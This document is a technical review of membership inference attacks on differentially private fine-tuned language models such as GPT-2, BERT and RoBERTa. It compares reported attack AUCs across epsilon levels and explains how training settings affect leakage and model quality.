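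The experiment used records of 101,766 hospital stays by patients with diabetes, each turned into about 400 tokens of text using fixed templates. 20% of the records were set aside as non-members, and most of the rest were used to train GPT-2 with LoRA for three epochs. The attack splits each text into an opening and an ending, then scores the text by the average log probability the model gives to the ending.

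The table compares seven existing methods of private training with the controller. The AUC range covers those seven and two variants of the controller.

| ε | AUC, all methods | AUC, fixed clipping and noise | Perplexity, best existing method | Perplexity, controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.359–0.367 | 0.366 | 2.14 | 1.49 |
| 2 | 0.357–0.367 | 0.365 | 1.62 | 1.36 |
| 4 | 0.357–0.367 | 0.366 | 1.55 | 1.34 |
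| 5 | 0.356–0.368 | 0.366 | 1.53 | 1.33 |
| 8 | 0.354–0.369 | 0.366 | 1.50 | 1.38 |

The perplexities are close to 1 because the templates make most of the text predictable.

An AUC further from 0.5 in either direction indicates more leakage. At an AUC of 0.36, a random non-member outscores a random member 64% of the time, so an attacker who knew this could label the low-scoring texts as members and get an AUC of 0.64. Khadangi and colleagues treat a lower AUC as less leakage and so count the controller's slightly lower scores as better privacy, but those scores are, if anything, slightly worse.

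If the guarantee holds, membership cannot explain these scores. At ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, Gaussian noise limits the AUC to 0.54. The limit also applies to the reversed attack, so the AUC cannot be below 0.46, apart from sampling error. Allowing for one record replacing another widens the range to about 0.42 to 0.58, which still excludes 0.366. The score also stays within 0.001 as epsilon rises from 0.5 to 8, whereas leakage should vary with epsilon.

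The same bias appears in Llama-3.2-1B, a newer model with about a billion parameters, which scored between 0.332 and 0.356 on the same records. Something about the records or the scoring therefore makes the members look less familiar. Khadangi and colleagues don't say whether they shuffled the hospital stays before setting some aside. If the file is ordered by date or hospital, members and non-members could differ for reasons unrelated to training.

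The attack's figures suggest another problem. A perplexity between 1.3 and 2.1 on held-out records corresponds to an average log probability between −0.3 and −0.8 per token, but the endings the attack scored averaged between −3.6 and −5.2. Either the endings were much harder to predict than the rest of the text, or the attack didn't present the text in the form the model was trained on.

The controller's stated epsilon is probably too low, so its better perplexity at equal epsilon may come with weaker privacy than the other methods provide. It chooses clipping norms and noise from exact gradient lengths and losses, which are private data, and the accountant doesn't count what those choices reveal. It also clips each pair of LoRA matrices separately and adds noise in proportion to that pair's clipping norm. With 12 pairs, one for each layer of the smallest GPT-2, one record can change the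 whole scaled gradient by √12, about 3.5 times as much as the accountant assumes.

### Scoring the untuned model

Running the same attack on GPT-2 before fine-tuning can detect biased member sets. The model has not yet trained on either group, so any AUC away from 0.5 means that the groups differ or the scoring is flawed. These invented results show how to interpret a private model's score against that control.

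| AUC, untuned model | AUC, private model | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | 0.58 | No sign of leakage |
| 0.50 | 0.58 | Leakage, which would need a weak guarantee |
| 0.36 | 0.36 | No sign of leakage |
| 0.30 | 0.36 | Members became easier to recognise, but the bias hides it |

The last row is the most likely to mislead an auditor. Without the control, they would see 0.36 and might conclude that the model is safer than guessing.

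Jawad and colleagues did not report an attack on the untuned model, but its perplexity was already slightly lower on the member notes than on the non-member notes (51.9 against 52.3). This difference probably explains why the loss attack scores 0.504 to 0.506 on every private model.

The same small difference can explain why the ratio attack, which divides a note's loss after fine-tuning by its loss before, scores just below 0.5. At ε = 6.37, the perplexities imply ratios of 0.8308 for members and 0.8301 for non-members. The members started with a lower loss and had less room to improve, so they look slightly less like members to the attack. This is only a rough check because the perplexities are rounded, but it gets the direction right for both attacks.

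The untuned model fails as a control when it is also the attack's reference, because the two losses are identical, every text gets the same score and the AUC is exactly 0.5 even if the two groups differ. Fine-tuning can also change which group is easier to predict without memorising anything, for instance if the training articles come from the same months as the members. In both cases, a better control is a model fine-tuned on a third set of texts that includes none from either group.

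Researchers can also swap the training and held-out sets. Suppose the first model trains on set A, and the attack separates A from B with an AUC of 0.58. A second model then trains on B, and the attack scores both sets with A still labelled as members. If differences between the sets cause the whole effect, the second AUC will also be about 0.58. If leakage causes it, the second AUC will be about 0.42. Half the difference between the two AUCs estimates the leakage, so a second AUC of 0.56 would mean a leak of about 0.01 and a bias of about 0.07.

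Neither Du and colleagues nor Khadangi and colleagues report such a control. Their results don't show how much leakage remains, but they still support the conclusion that leakage does not grow noticeably with epsilon over the tested range, because a constant bias would not hide a steady rise.

### Newer models at ε = 10, 50 and 100

Lu, Chi and colleagues tested larger epsilons on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions, in *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025). They fine-tuned it for three epochs with LoRA and DP-SGD, then ran ten attacks.

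Their own attack, in-context probing, gives the model a hint before it predicts a text. The hint can be a similar text or a partly masked copy of the text itself. A model that was trained on the text gains little from the hint, so its predictions should improve less for members than for non-members.

| Attack | ε = 10 | ε = 50 | ε = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.508 | 0.508 | 0.512 |
| Reference model | 0.516 | 0.520 | 0.525 |
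| Self-prompt calibration | 0.524 | 0.530 | 0.533 |
| In-context probing, masked or altered copies | 0.524 | 0.531 | 0.537 |

All ten attacks score higher at ε = 50 than at ε = 10, and higher again at ε = 100. Leakage seems to be starting to return, but the evidence is weak because the ten attacks were run on the same three models and so are not independent confirmations. Lu and colleagues used 500 non-members in another test. If this test used 500 members and 500 non-members, the standard error would be about 0.018, and the best score at ε = 100 would be only two standard errors above guessing. The differences between epsilons are more reliable than the scores if all three models were tested on the same texts, because the errors would then largely cancel.

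The private results also have no matching run without privacy. LoRA, a small model and a low learning rate may keep leakage down even without the noise. In a separate experiment without privacy, the loss attack reached an AUC of 0.62 against LoRA at the same rank, and the best version of in-context probing reached 0.80, but that experiment may have used a different model.

Attacks on Jawad and colleagues' Qwen model scored 0.50 at the same nominal ε of 100, even though they trained all its weights and it leaked heavily without differential privacy. The clipping norm of 100 is probably the reason, since runs with the same epsilon can differ greatly in how much noise the typical example gets.

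Scores for larger models can also rise with epsilon for reasons unrelated to membership. Khadangi and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, using AutoClip, which adjusts the clipping norm automatically. The model's AUC rose from 0.353 at ε = 0.5 to 0.501 at ε = 4 and 0.640 at ε = 8. However, the average log probability of the scored endings was about −11, which is worse than the −10.4 that would result from treating every token in Mistral's vocabulary as equally likely. A model that had memorised these texts would score better than that, so the rise more likely comes from a fault in the model or the scoring than from leakage.

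The rough estimate of 0.52 for an attacker who has only the finished model from Jawad and colleagues' least noisy run can be extended to weaker noise to suggest where leakage would return. On their schedule, a note contributes at most about 0.028/σ standard deviations of the accumulated noise along its own gradient.

| σ | Approximate ε | Estimated AUC, finished model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 6 | 0.52 |
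| 0.16 | 170 | 0.55 |
| 0.08 | 900 | 0.60 |
| 0.04 | 4,000 | 0.69 |

The epsilons are so high because a δ of 0.00001 has to cover the rare note that joins about 13 batches instead of the usual three. The AUC estimate makes the same simplifications as before and assumes the attacker knows the note's gradient and where the model would have ended up without the note. Real attackers know less, so they would probably need even weaker noise to reach these scores. By these estimates, a GPT-2 sweep that stops at ε = 8 falls well short of the range where leakage should become easy to measure. Jagannatha and colleagues' clinical runs, with noise multipliers as low as 0.0001, reach that range.

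## Attack success against BERT and RoBERTa at different epsilon levels

Some researchers fine-tune BERT with differential privacy by continuing its original training on private text, to improve its prediction of hidden tokens. Others add an output layer and train the model to classify private texts, often using RoBERTa, a version of BERT with longer pre-training. In both cases, attacks usually fell to near chance even when the noise was so small that epsilon was in the thousands or higher. Model quality differed much more between the two. At ε below 1, BERT predicted hidden tokens worse than it had before fine-tuning, while RoBERTa classifiers at ε = 2 lost between 2 and 7 points of accuracy.

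### BERT as a language model of hospital notes

Jagannatha and colleagues trained BERT, GPT-2 and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records with 695 million tokens from about 46,000 patients. They trained on 70% of the patients and took non-members from the rest. The differentially private runs used a clipping norm of 1, a δ of 0.000001, three epochs and at most 50 text samples per patient.

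They ran a loss attack, an attention attack and a gradient attack. The loss attack used the average training loss as its threshold. For the other two, they trained classifiers on a fifth of the texts and tested them on the rest. Without differential privacy, the attacks' advantage stayed below 10% in every test. The gradient attack on GPT-2 was the strongest, at 7%, and DistilBERT leaked least, at about 2%.

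In the table, each advantage is the highest over the three epochs, and BERT's loss is the masked-language-model loss on held-out notes after one epoch.

| σ | ε after one epoch | BERT, loss attack | BERT, attention attack | GPT-2, attention attack | BERT's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | – | – | 3.49 |
| No privacy | – | – | – | – | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 9%, probably a misprint | 1.1% | 0.9% | 6.15 |
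| 1 | 0.63 | 0.2% | 1.1% | 1.4% | 5.65 |
| 0.1 | 403 | 0.3% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 3.82 |
| 0.01 | Over 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 1.4% | 2.00 |
| 0.001 | Over 1,000 | 0.03% | 1.7% | 1.7% | 1.18 |
| 0.0001 | Over 1,000 | 0.3% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 0.85 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | Over 1,000 | 0.5% | 1.6% | 1.8% | 0.75 |

The 9% figure is hard to believe because it appears at the heaviest noise, and Jagannatha and colleagues report that the loss attack always did worse than the attention attack.

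The attention attack's 1% is probably not leakage either, because it hardly changes between σ = 2 and σ = 0.01, and reporting the best of three epochs favours lucky results. If the attack would score about 1% without any leakage, the only visible leakage from BERT is the rise to about 1.7% at σ = 0.001 and below.

Before private training, BERT gave each hidden token a typical probability of about 1 in 33. After one private epoch at σ = 1, that had fallen to about 1 in 280, and a second epoch raised the loss from 5.65 to 6.76. Private training improved on the original BERT only at σ = 0.01 or less. At σ = 0.01, a single appearance in a batch gives an average privacy loss of 5,000, so none of these runs combined a meaningful guarantee with a better language model.

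This does not show that private training on clinical notes has to fail. Jawad and colleagues' GPT-2 kept 31% of its learning at ε = 0.22, so the training recipe probably matters a lot. The sweep also has no run between ε = 0.63 and ε = 403, the range most private language models use.

The smallest epsilon probably overstates the privacy loss. At σ = 2, it was 0.223 after both one and three epochs, although more training should increase it. Rényi accounting adds a term of ln(1/δ)/(α − 1), where α is the order of the divergence. If the accountant tried orders only up to 63, this term alone is at least 0.223, however small the actual privacy loss.

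The guarantee is much weaker for a whole patient than for a single sample. Jagannatha and colleagues give the standard rule for k related texts, which multiplies ε by k and δ by k × e^((k − 1)ε). For a patient with 50 samples and a reported ε of 0.223, ε rises to about 11 and δ to about 2.8. Because a δ above 1 guarantees nothing, the reported figure does not protect such a patient, though a tighter accountant might give a useful one.

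Jagannatha and colleagues also fine-tuned the BERT models on MedNLI, which tests whether one clinical statement follows from another. Every private model scored between 78.6% and 81.0%, against a published 77.6% for ordinary BERT, and the researchers count this as improved usefulness. However, they averaged the best three of eight runs, which raises the scores, and took the 77.6% from another group's experiment. The model trained at σ = 2 scored 79.6% after one epoch, although it was far worse than ordinary BERT at predicting clinical text. Training on MedNLI's 12,626 examples probably repaired most of the damage. With 1,421 test questions, the standard error is about one point, so MedNLI can't rank the noise levels.

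### Clipping with almost no noise

Noise at σ = 10⁻²⁰ disappears when the computer rounds the gradients, so that run tests clipping by itself. The GPT-2 sweep on clinical notes included no such test. On GPT-2, the strongest attack's advantage fell from 7% without differential privacy to apparently about 2% in the runs with the least noise. Clipping by itself raised BERT's loss only slightly, from 0.59 to 0.75.

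Clipping may not account for all of the protection, because the private runs trained for three epochs instead of four and used fewer texts from patients with long records. An attacker who pools a patient's texts can also recover some of the signal. The gradient attack reached an advantage of 5% at σ = 10⁻²⁰ when it scored groups of texts together.

Amit and colleagues trained RoBERTa on film reviews at epsilons ranging from small values to ones too large to give a meaningful theoretical guarantee. Accuracy rose with epsilon, but the membership inference attack's AUC rose only marginally. The private runs also used batches of 250 texts, compared with 128 in the non-private runs. In separate tests without privacy, larger batches lowered the attack's AUC even when the models were about equally accurate. Gradient clipping and batch size may therefore explain much of the protection at very large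 epsilons.

A likely reason is that a classifier soon fits most of its training texts and can then lower its loss further only by memorising the few it still gets wrong, such as a sarcastic or mislabelled review. Those texts have large gradients, so clipping affects them most.

This protection holds only against the attacks the researchers tried. Clipping without noise gives no guarantee. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* warns that weak attacks can greatly understate leakage.

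### Classifiers at ε = 2 and ε = 8

Amit and colleagues also compared RoBERTa with and without privacy at ε = 2, on 10,000 film reviews labelled positive or negative and 13,000 tweets labelled hateful or not. *PrivLM-Bench* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) makes the same comparison for BERT and RoBERTa at ε = 8 on QNLI, where the model judges whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. The table covers full fine-tuning.

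| Model and task | ε | AUC, no privacy | AUC, private | TPR at 1% FPR, no privacy | TPR at 1% FPR, private | Accuracy, no privacy | Accuracy, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, film reviews | 2 | 0.630 | 0.526 | 1.2% | 1.0% | 89.3% | 87.1% |
| RoBERTa, tweets | 2 | 0.798 | 0.543 | 2.6% | 1.3% | 79.1% | 72.4% |
| BERT base, QNLI | 8 | 0.501 | 0.501 | 1.1% | 1.0% | 90.1% | 77.7% |
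| BERT large, QNLI | 8 | 0.500 | 0.498 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 90.9% | 81.1% |
| RoBERTa base, QNLI | 8 | 0.649 | 0.503 | 10.4% | 0.9% | 91.7% | 79.7% |
| RoBERTa large, QNLI | 8 | 0.611 | 0.502 | 9.3% | 1.0% | 93.4% | 84.3% |

The RoBERTa results on QNLI are the best evidence in the table that private training stops a working attack. Li and colleagues trained 128 extra models on random subsets of the data to estimate how a model's output on each text differs when that text was in its training data. At a 1% false positive rate, the attack identified about 10% of members when the model was trained without privacy, but did no better than guessing at ε = 8. The privacy guarantee at ε = 8 would by itself allow an almost perfect attack.

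The BERT results can't be used to assess privacy, because the same attack also failed on BERT without any protection. Li and colleagues list this failure as a limitation but don't explain why an attack that worked on RoBERTa did no better than guessing on BERT.

Without differential privacy, Amit and colleagues' attack had a high AUC on tweets but identified few members at a 1% false positive rate. This is common in attacks on classifiers. For example, if RoBERTa correctly labels all its training tweets and 79.1% of new ones, an attacker who flags every correctly labelled tweet finds all the members but also flags 79.1% of the non-members. The attacker's advantage (true positive rate minus false positive rate) is 0.21, but the attacker can be confident only that the mislabelled tweets are non-members.

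The private AUCs of 0.526 and 0.543 may be partly a product of the test. In each of 20 repetitions, Amit and colleagues tried many kinds of attack model and kept the best. Each AUC came from 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, which gives it a standard error of about 0.013. If they chose the best attack using the same texts they scored it on, even an attack with no information would end up above 0.5. Results on Flan-T5 suggest that this happened, since the attack's AUC on the same film reviews was 0.529 without privacy and between 0.522 and 0.527 under every defence. The 0.526 for RoBERTa on film reviews therefore probably reflects guessing, while the 0.543 on tweets might include a little leakage.

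Private training lost more of the accuracy gained over guessing on the tweets than on the film reviews. Always choosing the more common label gets about 60% on the tweets, and private RoBERTa kept about two thirds of the non-private model's gain over that baseline. On the film reviews, where guessing gets about 50%, it kept about 94% of the gain. On MNLI, a three-way test of whether one sentence follows from another, training at ε = 8 lowered the smaller BERT's accuracy from 83.0% to 65.2%, but the larger RoBERTa's only from 90.1% to 83.5%.

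LoRA without any noise also lowered RoBERTa's AUC, to 0.580 on film reviews and 0.582 on tweets, with accuracies of 88.2% and 79.8%. Adding differential privacy at ε = 2 brought the AUCs down to 0.526 and 0.536, with accuracies of 87.4% and 74.0%. On tweets, differential privacy provided a formal guarantee and lowered AUC by about 0.05 more, but it reduced accuracy by nearly six points.

Attack scores can vary at the same epsilon. Amit and colleagues trained RoBERTa at ε = 2 with clipping norms of 0.08, 0.09 and 0.1 and with three, six or ten epochs. The attack's AUC ranged from 0.519 to 0.534 on film reviews and from 0.532 to 0.557 on tweets. They think a higher clipping norm tends to protect better because it comes with more noise. That is doubtful, since a higher norm also lets through proportionally larger gradients, and their optimizer largely cancels scaling that affects gradients and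 noise equally. The number of epochs may matter more. On tweets, the average AUC rose from 0.535 at three epochs to 0.551 at ten, although film reviews showed no such trend. They seem to have trained one model per setting, so chance differences between runs could also explain much of the range.

### Large and small training sets

The number of training texts strongly affects how much a classifier leaks. In *On the Privacy-Utility Trade-Off in Differentially Private Hierarchical Text Classification* (2021), Wunderlich, Bernau and colleagues trained BERT to sort texts into categories and subcategories. Their attacker has the model's weights and knows half of the training texts, which it uses to train a neural network that recognises members from losses and gradients.

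| Texts | Number in training | ε at σ = 0.1 | ε at σ = 0.5 | ε at σ = 1 | ε at σ = 3 | Attack on BERT falls to chance at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product descriptions | 41,625 | 5,902 | 6.58 | 1.04 | 0.29 | σ = 1 |
| Wikipedia introductions | 240,942 | 24,741 | 4.88 | 0.81 | 0.21 | σ = 0.1 |
| News articles | 651,585 | 21,597 | 4.40 | 0.77 | 0.22 | σ = 0.1 |

On the two larger datasets, the least noise Wunderlich and colleagues tried was enough to stop the attack. The product descriptions needed σ = 1, which corresponds to an epsilon of 1.04. In their discussion, they give an epsilon of 1.5 for BERT, but in their list of epsilons that is the value for a simpler model.

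The reported epsilons for the two larger datasets are probably too low. For BERT on these datasets, Wunderlich and colleagues averaged the gradients of four texts before clipping. One text can then reverse the direction of the clipped average, changing it by up to 2C instead of C. This halves the effective noise multiplier, so σ = 0.5 may give only the protection of σ = 0.25.

Even without differential privacy, the attack guessed membership correctly only 53.1% of the time on the product descriptions. To find out why, a follow-up experiment retrained BERT, again without differential privacy, under conditions that should make it leak more.

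| Training texts | Epochs | Attack accuracy | BERT's accuracy on new texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41,625 | 14 | 53.1% | 89.3% |
| 41,625 | 100 | 54.0% | 91.4% |
| 4,000 | 30 | 64.6% | 78.5% |
| 400 | 30 | 75.0% | 37.8% |

The last column gives accuracy at the third level of categories. Training for 100 epochs barely helped the attacker, although the average loss on new texts doubled. The increase came from a few texts with very high losses, while the typical loss on new texts fell, as it did for members. Cutting the training set to 4,000 texts helped the attacker far more.

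The small-data experiments were run only without differential privacy, so there is no private result for the cases where BERT leaked most. A hospital with a few thousand labelled notes is closer to those cases than to the dataset of 41,625 product descriptions. With the same noise and batch size, it would also get a weaker privacy guarantee, because each note would appear in a larger share of the batches.

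### Recent sweeps and mismatched texts

Few researchers have published epsilon sweeps against BERT in 2025 or 2026. The main sweep, in *Empirical Calibration and Metric Differential Privacy in Language Models* (Faustini, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025), covers attacks on BERT and GPT-2 classifiers at epsilons from 1 to 1,000,000. The researchers trained only the top layers (about 592,000 of BERT's 108 million parameters and 3,072 of GPT-2's 124 million), so their results provide little evidence about full fine-tuning.

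Attacks on models with ordinary training did so poorly that Faustini and colleagues left the results out. They then trained for more epochs or with smaller batches to make the models overfit. The table gives the AUC of the neighbourhood attack and of a reference attack, which compares the target model with ten similar ones. IMDb and SST-2 contain film reviews, and CoLA contains sentences labelled grammatical or ungrammatical.

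| ε | BERT, IMDb, reference | GPT-2, IMDb, reference | BERT, SST-2, neighbourhood | BERT, CoLA, neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 0.574 | 0.582 | 0.643 | 0.326 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.529 | 0.544 | 0.617 | 0.528 |
| 10,000 | 0.522 | 0.539 | 0.587 | 0.587 |
| 100 | 0.516 | 0.534 | 0.532 | 0.607 |
| 10 | 0.512 | 0.522 | 0.526 | 0.627 |
| 1 | 0.518 | 0.515 | 0.520 | 0.649 |

The IMDb results look like ordinary leakage. Most of the drop in AUC comes with the first small amount of noise, and GPT-2's AUC keeps falling slowly as epsilon shrinks.

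The CoLA results can't be leakage, because the AUC rises as the noise grows. Against GPT-2 on CoLA, the neighbourhood attack had an AUC of 0.17 without privacy and 0.16 at ε = 1. Reversing its predictions at ε = 1 would give 0.84, far above what Gaussian noise allows at that epsilon. Faustini and colleagues balanced the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in the training set but not in the test set. If they drew non-members from the test set, members and non-members differed before any training.

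On SST-2, the attack's AUC falls steadily with epsilon, which is consistent with leakage, but a difference between the training texts and the new texts could also produce this decline. The other two attacks stayed near 0.5 on the same BERT models, which did no better on training texts than on new ones. The attack detects any difference between the two sets through the classifier's predictions, so the difference becomes harder to detect as noise makes those predictions less informative. A steady trend is therefore weaker evidence of leakage when the classifier also gets worse as noise increases.

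SST-2 is prone to this problem because its official training data consist largely of phrases cut from reviews, while its validation data are whole sentences. In *Empirical Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks on NLP Text Classifiers*, Novak and Abusaqer (2026) trained DistilBERT without differential privacy on 80% of the training data and used the validation sentences as non-members. A loss attack reached an AUC of 0.580. They also measured the average loss on the 20% of the training data they held back.

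| Texts | DistilBERT's loss | Word-count classifier's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Training texts (members) | 0.051 | 0.311 |
| Held-back training data | 0.234 | 0.350 |
| Validation sentences (non-members) | 0.447 | 0.455 |

Most of the word-count classifier's gap between members and non-members also appears between the two sets of unseen texts, so membership does not explain it. For DistilBERT, the difference between the unseen sets makes up about half of the gap. The held-back texts are an imperfect control because some are phrases from the same sentences as the training texts, so DistilBERT's true leakage probably lies between the two comparisons. Novak and Abusaqer also found that stopping after two epochs instead of three lowered the AUC to 0.565 with almost no loss of accuracy, but they did not test differential privacy.

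### Why BERT seems to leak less than GPT-2

Jagannatha and colleagues found that GPT-2 leaked more than BERT without differential privacy, although the two models are about the same size. They suggest that BERT's random masks hide part of the signal. In each epoch, BERT learns to predict about 15% of a note's tokens, while GPT-2 learns to predict all of them. If BERT's masks change every epoch, after three epochs it has predicted about 39% of the tokens at least once, while GPT-2 has predicted every token three times. The attacker doesn't know which tokens BERT had to predict, so they have to test it on new random masks, which mostly cover tokens it never had to predict.

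The choice of attack also matters. Mireshghallah and colleagues' ratio attack succeeded against clinical BERT models, but Jagannatha and colleagues did not include it in their sweep. Their near-zero advantages for private BERT show that simple attacks fail at σ = 0.01, though the ratio attack might still succeed there.

A BERT classifier learns to predict only the label, so an attacker gets a single set of label probabilities for each text. The usual loss attack also needs the correct label. If the classifier assigns diagnoses, the attacker must already know the patient's diagnosis or guess it.

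GPT-2 can learn a classification task in a way that exposes more about its training data. Li and colleagues turned each QNLI example into a passage ending with its label and trained GPT-2 to predict every token. The private runs again used ε = 8.

| Model | AUC, no privacy | AUC, private | Accuracy, no privacy | Accuracy, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.552 | 0.529 | 52.2% | 50.0% |
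| GPT-2 medium | 0.593 | 0.537 | 58.2% | 53.6% |
| GPT-2 large | 0.675 | 0.522 | 67.4% | 55.3% |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.824 | 0.533 | 83.0% | 55.6% |

These scores aren't directly comparable with BERT's, because the attack on GPT-2 used the public GPT-2 as its reference instead of 128 extra models. The private GPT-2 scores are slightly but consistently above 0.5. The reported true positive rates come in steps of about 0.03 percentage points, which suggests about 3,300 members per test and a standard error of about 0.007, so the excess is unlikely to be chance. Li and colleagues also trained GPT-2 with prompt tuning, which adjusts only a few artificial tokens. Those private models scored between 0.486 and 0.502 on the same task, so a mismatch between members and non-members probably doesn't explain the excess either. Full fine-tuning may therefore leak a little membership information at ε = 8, even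 though GPT-2 had learned almost nothing about the task.

GPT-2 also leaked planted text. Li and colleagues inserted canaries, such as invented names and phone numbers, into the training data at least ten times each. They counted a canary as exposed if the model assigned it a higher probability than every similar canary they had left out. On QNLI, GPT-2 XL exposed 99.6% of the canaries without differential privacy and 42.5% at ε = 8. As with Du and colleagues' canary, the repetition weakens the formal guarantee.

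Classifiers are not always safer than language models. *De-identification is not enough* reports an attack on a classifier that assigns diagnosis codes to hospital notes, trained without differential privacy on 8,066 notes from which identifying details had been removed. The attack had an AUC of 0.79 and an advantage of 0.47, compared with an advantage of at most 0.07 for Jagannatha and colleagues' language models. The two studies used different attacks, and the language models were trained on far more data, hundreds of millions of tokens.

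## How training settings change utility and leakage at the same epsilon

Two groups fine-tuned all the weights of the smaller RoBERTa on MNLI at nearly the same epsilon and got very different accuracy. Yu, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, reached 53.1% at ε = 6.7, where guessing gets about 33%. Li, Tramèr and colleagues (2021), in *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners*, reached 83.3% at ε = 7.15. Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to Li and colleagues' larger batches and full-precision arithmetic, and they reproduced the better result with Li and colleagues' settings.

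### What the settings change

Many combinations of σ, q and T give the same epsilon. If we assume plain DP-SGD with a constant learning rate and gradients that stay the same throughout the run, two ratios give a rough idea of how each combination affects the finished model.

Over the whole run, the noise in any one direction has a standard deviation of σC√T/L. An example joins about qT batches and adds at most C/L each time, so its trace, in standard deviations of that noise, is at most

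q√T/σ.

Now take a pattern that many examples share, such as the usual order of sections in a clinical note. If it adds s to the average clipped gradient at every step, its ratio of signal to noise is

N × (s/C) × q√T/σ.

A good private model needs the first ratio to be small, so that individual examples are hard to detect, and the second to be large, so that the model learns well. Batch size, epochs and σ affect both ratios only through q√T/σ, so changing them to help the model learn also makes each example easier to detect. Only the dataset size N and the share s/C can improve learning without making examples easier to detect.

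In Jawad and colleagues' run at ε = 6.37, q√T/σ is 0.07. Yu and colleagues trained the smallest GPT-2 at ε = 6.0 to turn restaurant data into sentences, using 42,000 examples, batches of 128, 20 epochs and σ = 0.6, which gives a q√T/σ of 0.41. Because both this ratio and N are larger in Yu and colleagues' run, a shared pattern with the same s/C has 16 times the signal-to-noise ratio. The estimated AUC for an attacker who has only the finished model is also higher, at 0.61 compared with 0.52.

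### Batch size and epochs

*Empirical Privacy Variance* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists the noise multipliers that give ε = 4 and δ = 0.000001 on 180,000 examples. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's figures.

| Batch size | Steps | Epochs | σ | q√T/σ | Estimated AUC, finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 150 | 3.4 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| 2,048 | 1,000 | 11.4 | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
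| 4,096 | 500 | 11.4 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 22.8 | 1.14 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| 4,096 | 2,000 | 45.5 | 1.43 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 8,192 | 1,000 | 45.5 | 1.91 | 0.75 | 0.70 |

Going from 150 to 2,000 steps raises σ by less than a factor of two and doubles q√T/σ, so longer training helps at a fixed epsilon. Doubling the batch size for the same number of epochs raises q√T/σ by 20% at 11 epochs but only 6% at 46. At this epsilon, the ratio can't go much above 0.84, the μ of a single release with Gaussian noise.

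Real attacks should score below these estimates, but the estimates still differ by 0.10 across six runs with the same guarantee.

With the number of steps fixed, Li, Tramèr and colleagues found that larger batches almost always gave better models, although each run then processes more text. They also found that GPT-2 runs with a higher signal-to-noise ratio over the first 30 steps ended with better models, up to a certain batch size.

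Large batches were hard to fit in memory because DP-SGD needs a separate gradient for each example. For ten examples, the gradients of GPT-2's word-embedding layer alone take about 1.5 GB. Li, Tramèr and colleagues introduced ghost clipping, which computes the length of each example's gradient without storing the gradient. This brought memory use close to that of ordinary training.

Without differential privacy, extra epochs eventually increase memorization without lowering validation loss. In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters on student essays, invented job applications and medical cases. Memorization of sensitive details kept rising until about ten times as many epochs as it took to reach the lowest validation loss.

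### Clipping norm

A clipping norm C much larger than the typical gradient length adds unnecessary noise, because the noise scales with C. Suppose every gradient has length 2, of which 0.2 comes from a shared pattern, and let s be the length of that shared part after clipping. With C = 10, clipping changes nothing and s/C is 0.02. With C = 2, s/C is 0.1. With C = 0.1, every gradient shrinks twentyfold, so s falls to 0.01 and s/C is still 0.1. In this example, lowering C below the typical length therefore doesn't weaken the shared part relative to the noise, and Adam largely cancels the change of scale.

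Li, Tramèr and colleagues got their best models with a clipping norm C so small that it clipped almost every gradient, and they used C = 0.1 by default. Once C is small enough, its exact value seems to matter little. Hu and colleagues found that varying C within the recommended range barely changed quality or memorization, and Amit and colleagues' grid at ε = 2 suggests the same.

A clipping norm that is too large also makes a model look very private in membership inference attacks, because the model hardly learns anything. This probably happened in Jawad and colleagues' runs with a norm of 100.

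Some newer methods choose the clipping norm during training. *DP-LAC* (2026) describes one that estimates the norm privately from the data and needs no tuning of its own privacy settings. The comparison methods do need tuning, and doing it privately left them only ε/3 for training. Most published epsilons, including those of Hu and colleagues, leave out the privacy lost in tuning. Li, Tramèr and colleagues avoided most of this loss by tuning on one dataset and reusing the settings on the others.

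### Learning rate

The learning rate doesn't appear in the accountant's calculation or the two ratios, because it scales an example's contribution and the noise equally, but it has a large effect on quality. On the restaurant task at ε = 3, GPT-2 did best with large batches and a high learning rate, with a BLEU score of about 62 (BLEU measures overlap with human-written sentences on a scale from 0 to 100). Large batches mean fewer steps, so each step has to change the model more. Small batches with a low learning rate, the usual choice for ordinary fine-tuning, did considerably worse.

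An older rule of thumb is to multiply the batch size and the learning rate by the same factor. Li, Tramèr and colleagues found that it fails when q is below about 1/256. The rule depends on σ shrinking in proportion to √q, but at small q it shrinks more slowly, so small batches are noisier than they would be if the rule held.

*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports private LoRA runs at ε = 8 and 16 that used a larger scaling factor instead of a higher learning rate. This factor, α, multiplies LoRA's added matrices and was set to 512 instead of 32. The aim was to strengthen what the matrices learned without adding noise to the gradients. But α also multiplies the noise already in the matrices, so the effect is probably close to that of a higher learning rate.

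### Dataset size

More data improves both learning and privacy. Hu and colleagues also give the σ needed for ε = 4 on datasets of different sizes, using 500 steps and a batch size of 4,096. The last three columns are calculated as before.

| Training examples | σ | Signal-to-noise ratio of a shared pattern, relative to the first row | q√T/σ for one example | Estimated AUC, finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
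| 45,000 | 2.60 | 1.0 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| 90,000 | 1.46 | 1.8 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| 180,000 | 0.96 | 2.7 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| 360,000 | 0.75 | 3.5 | 0.34 | 0.59 |

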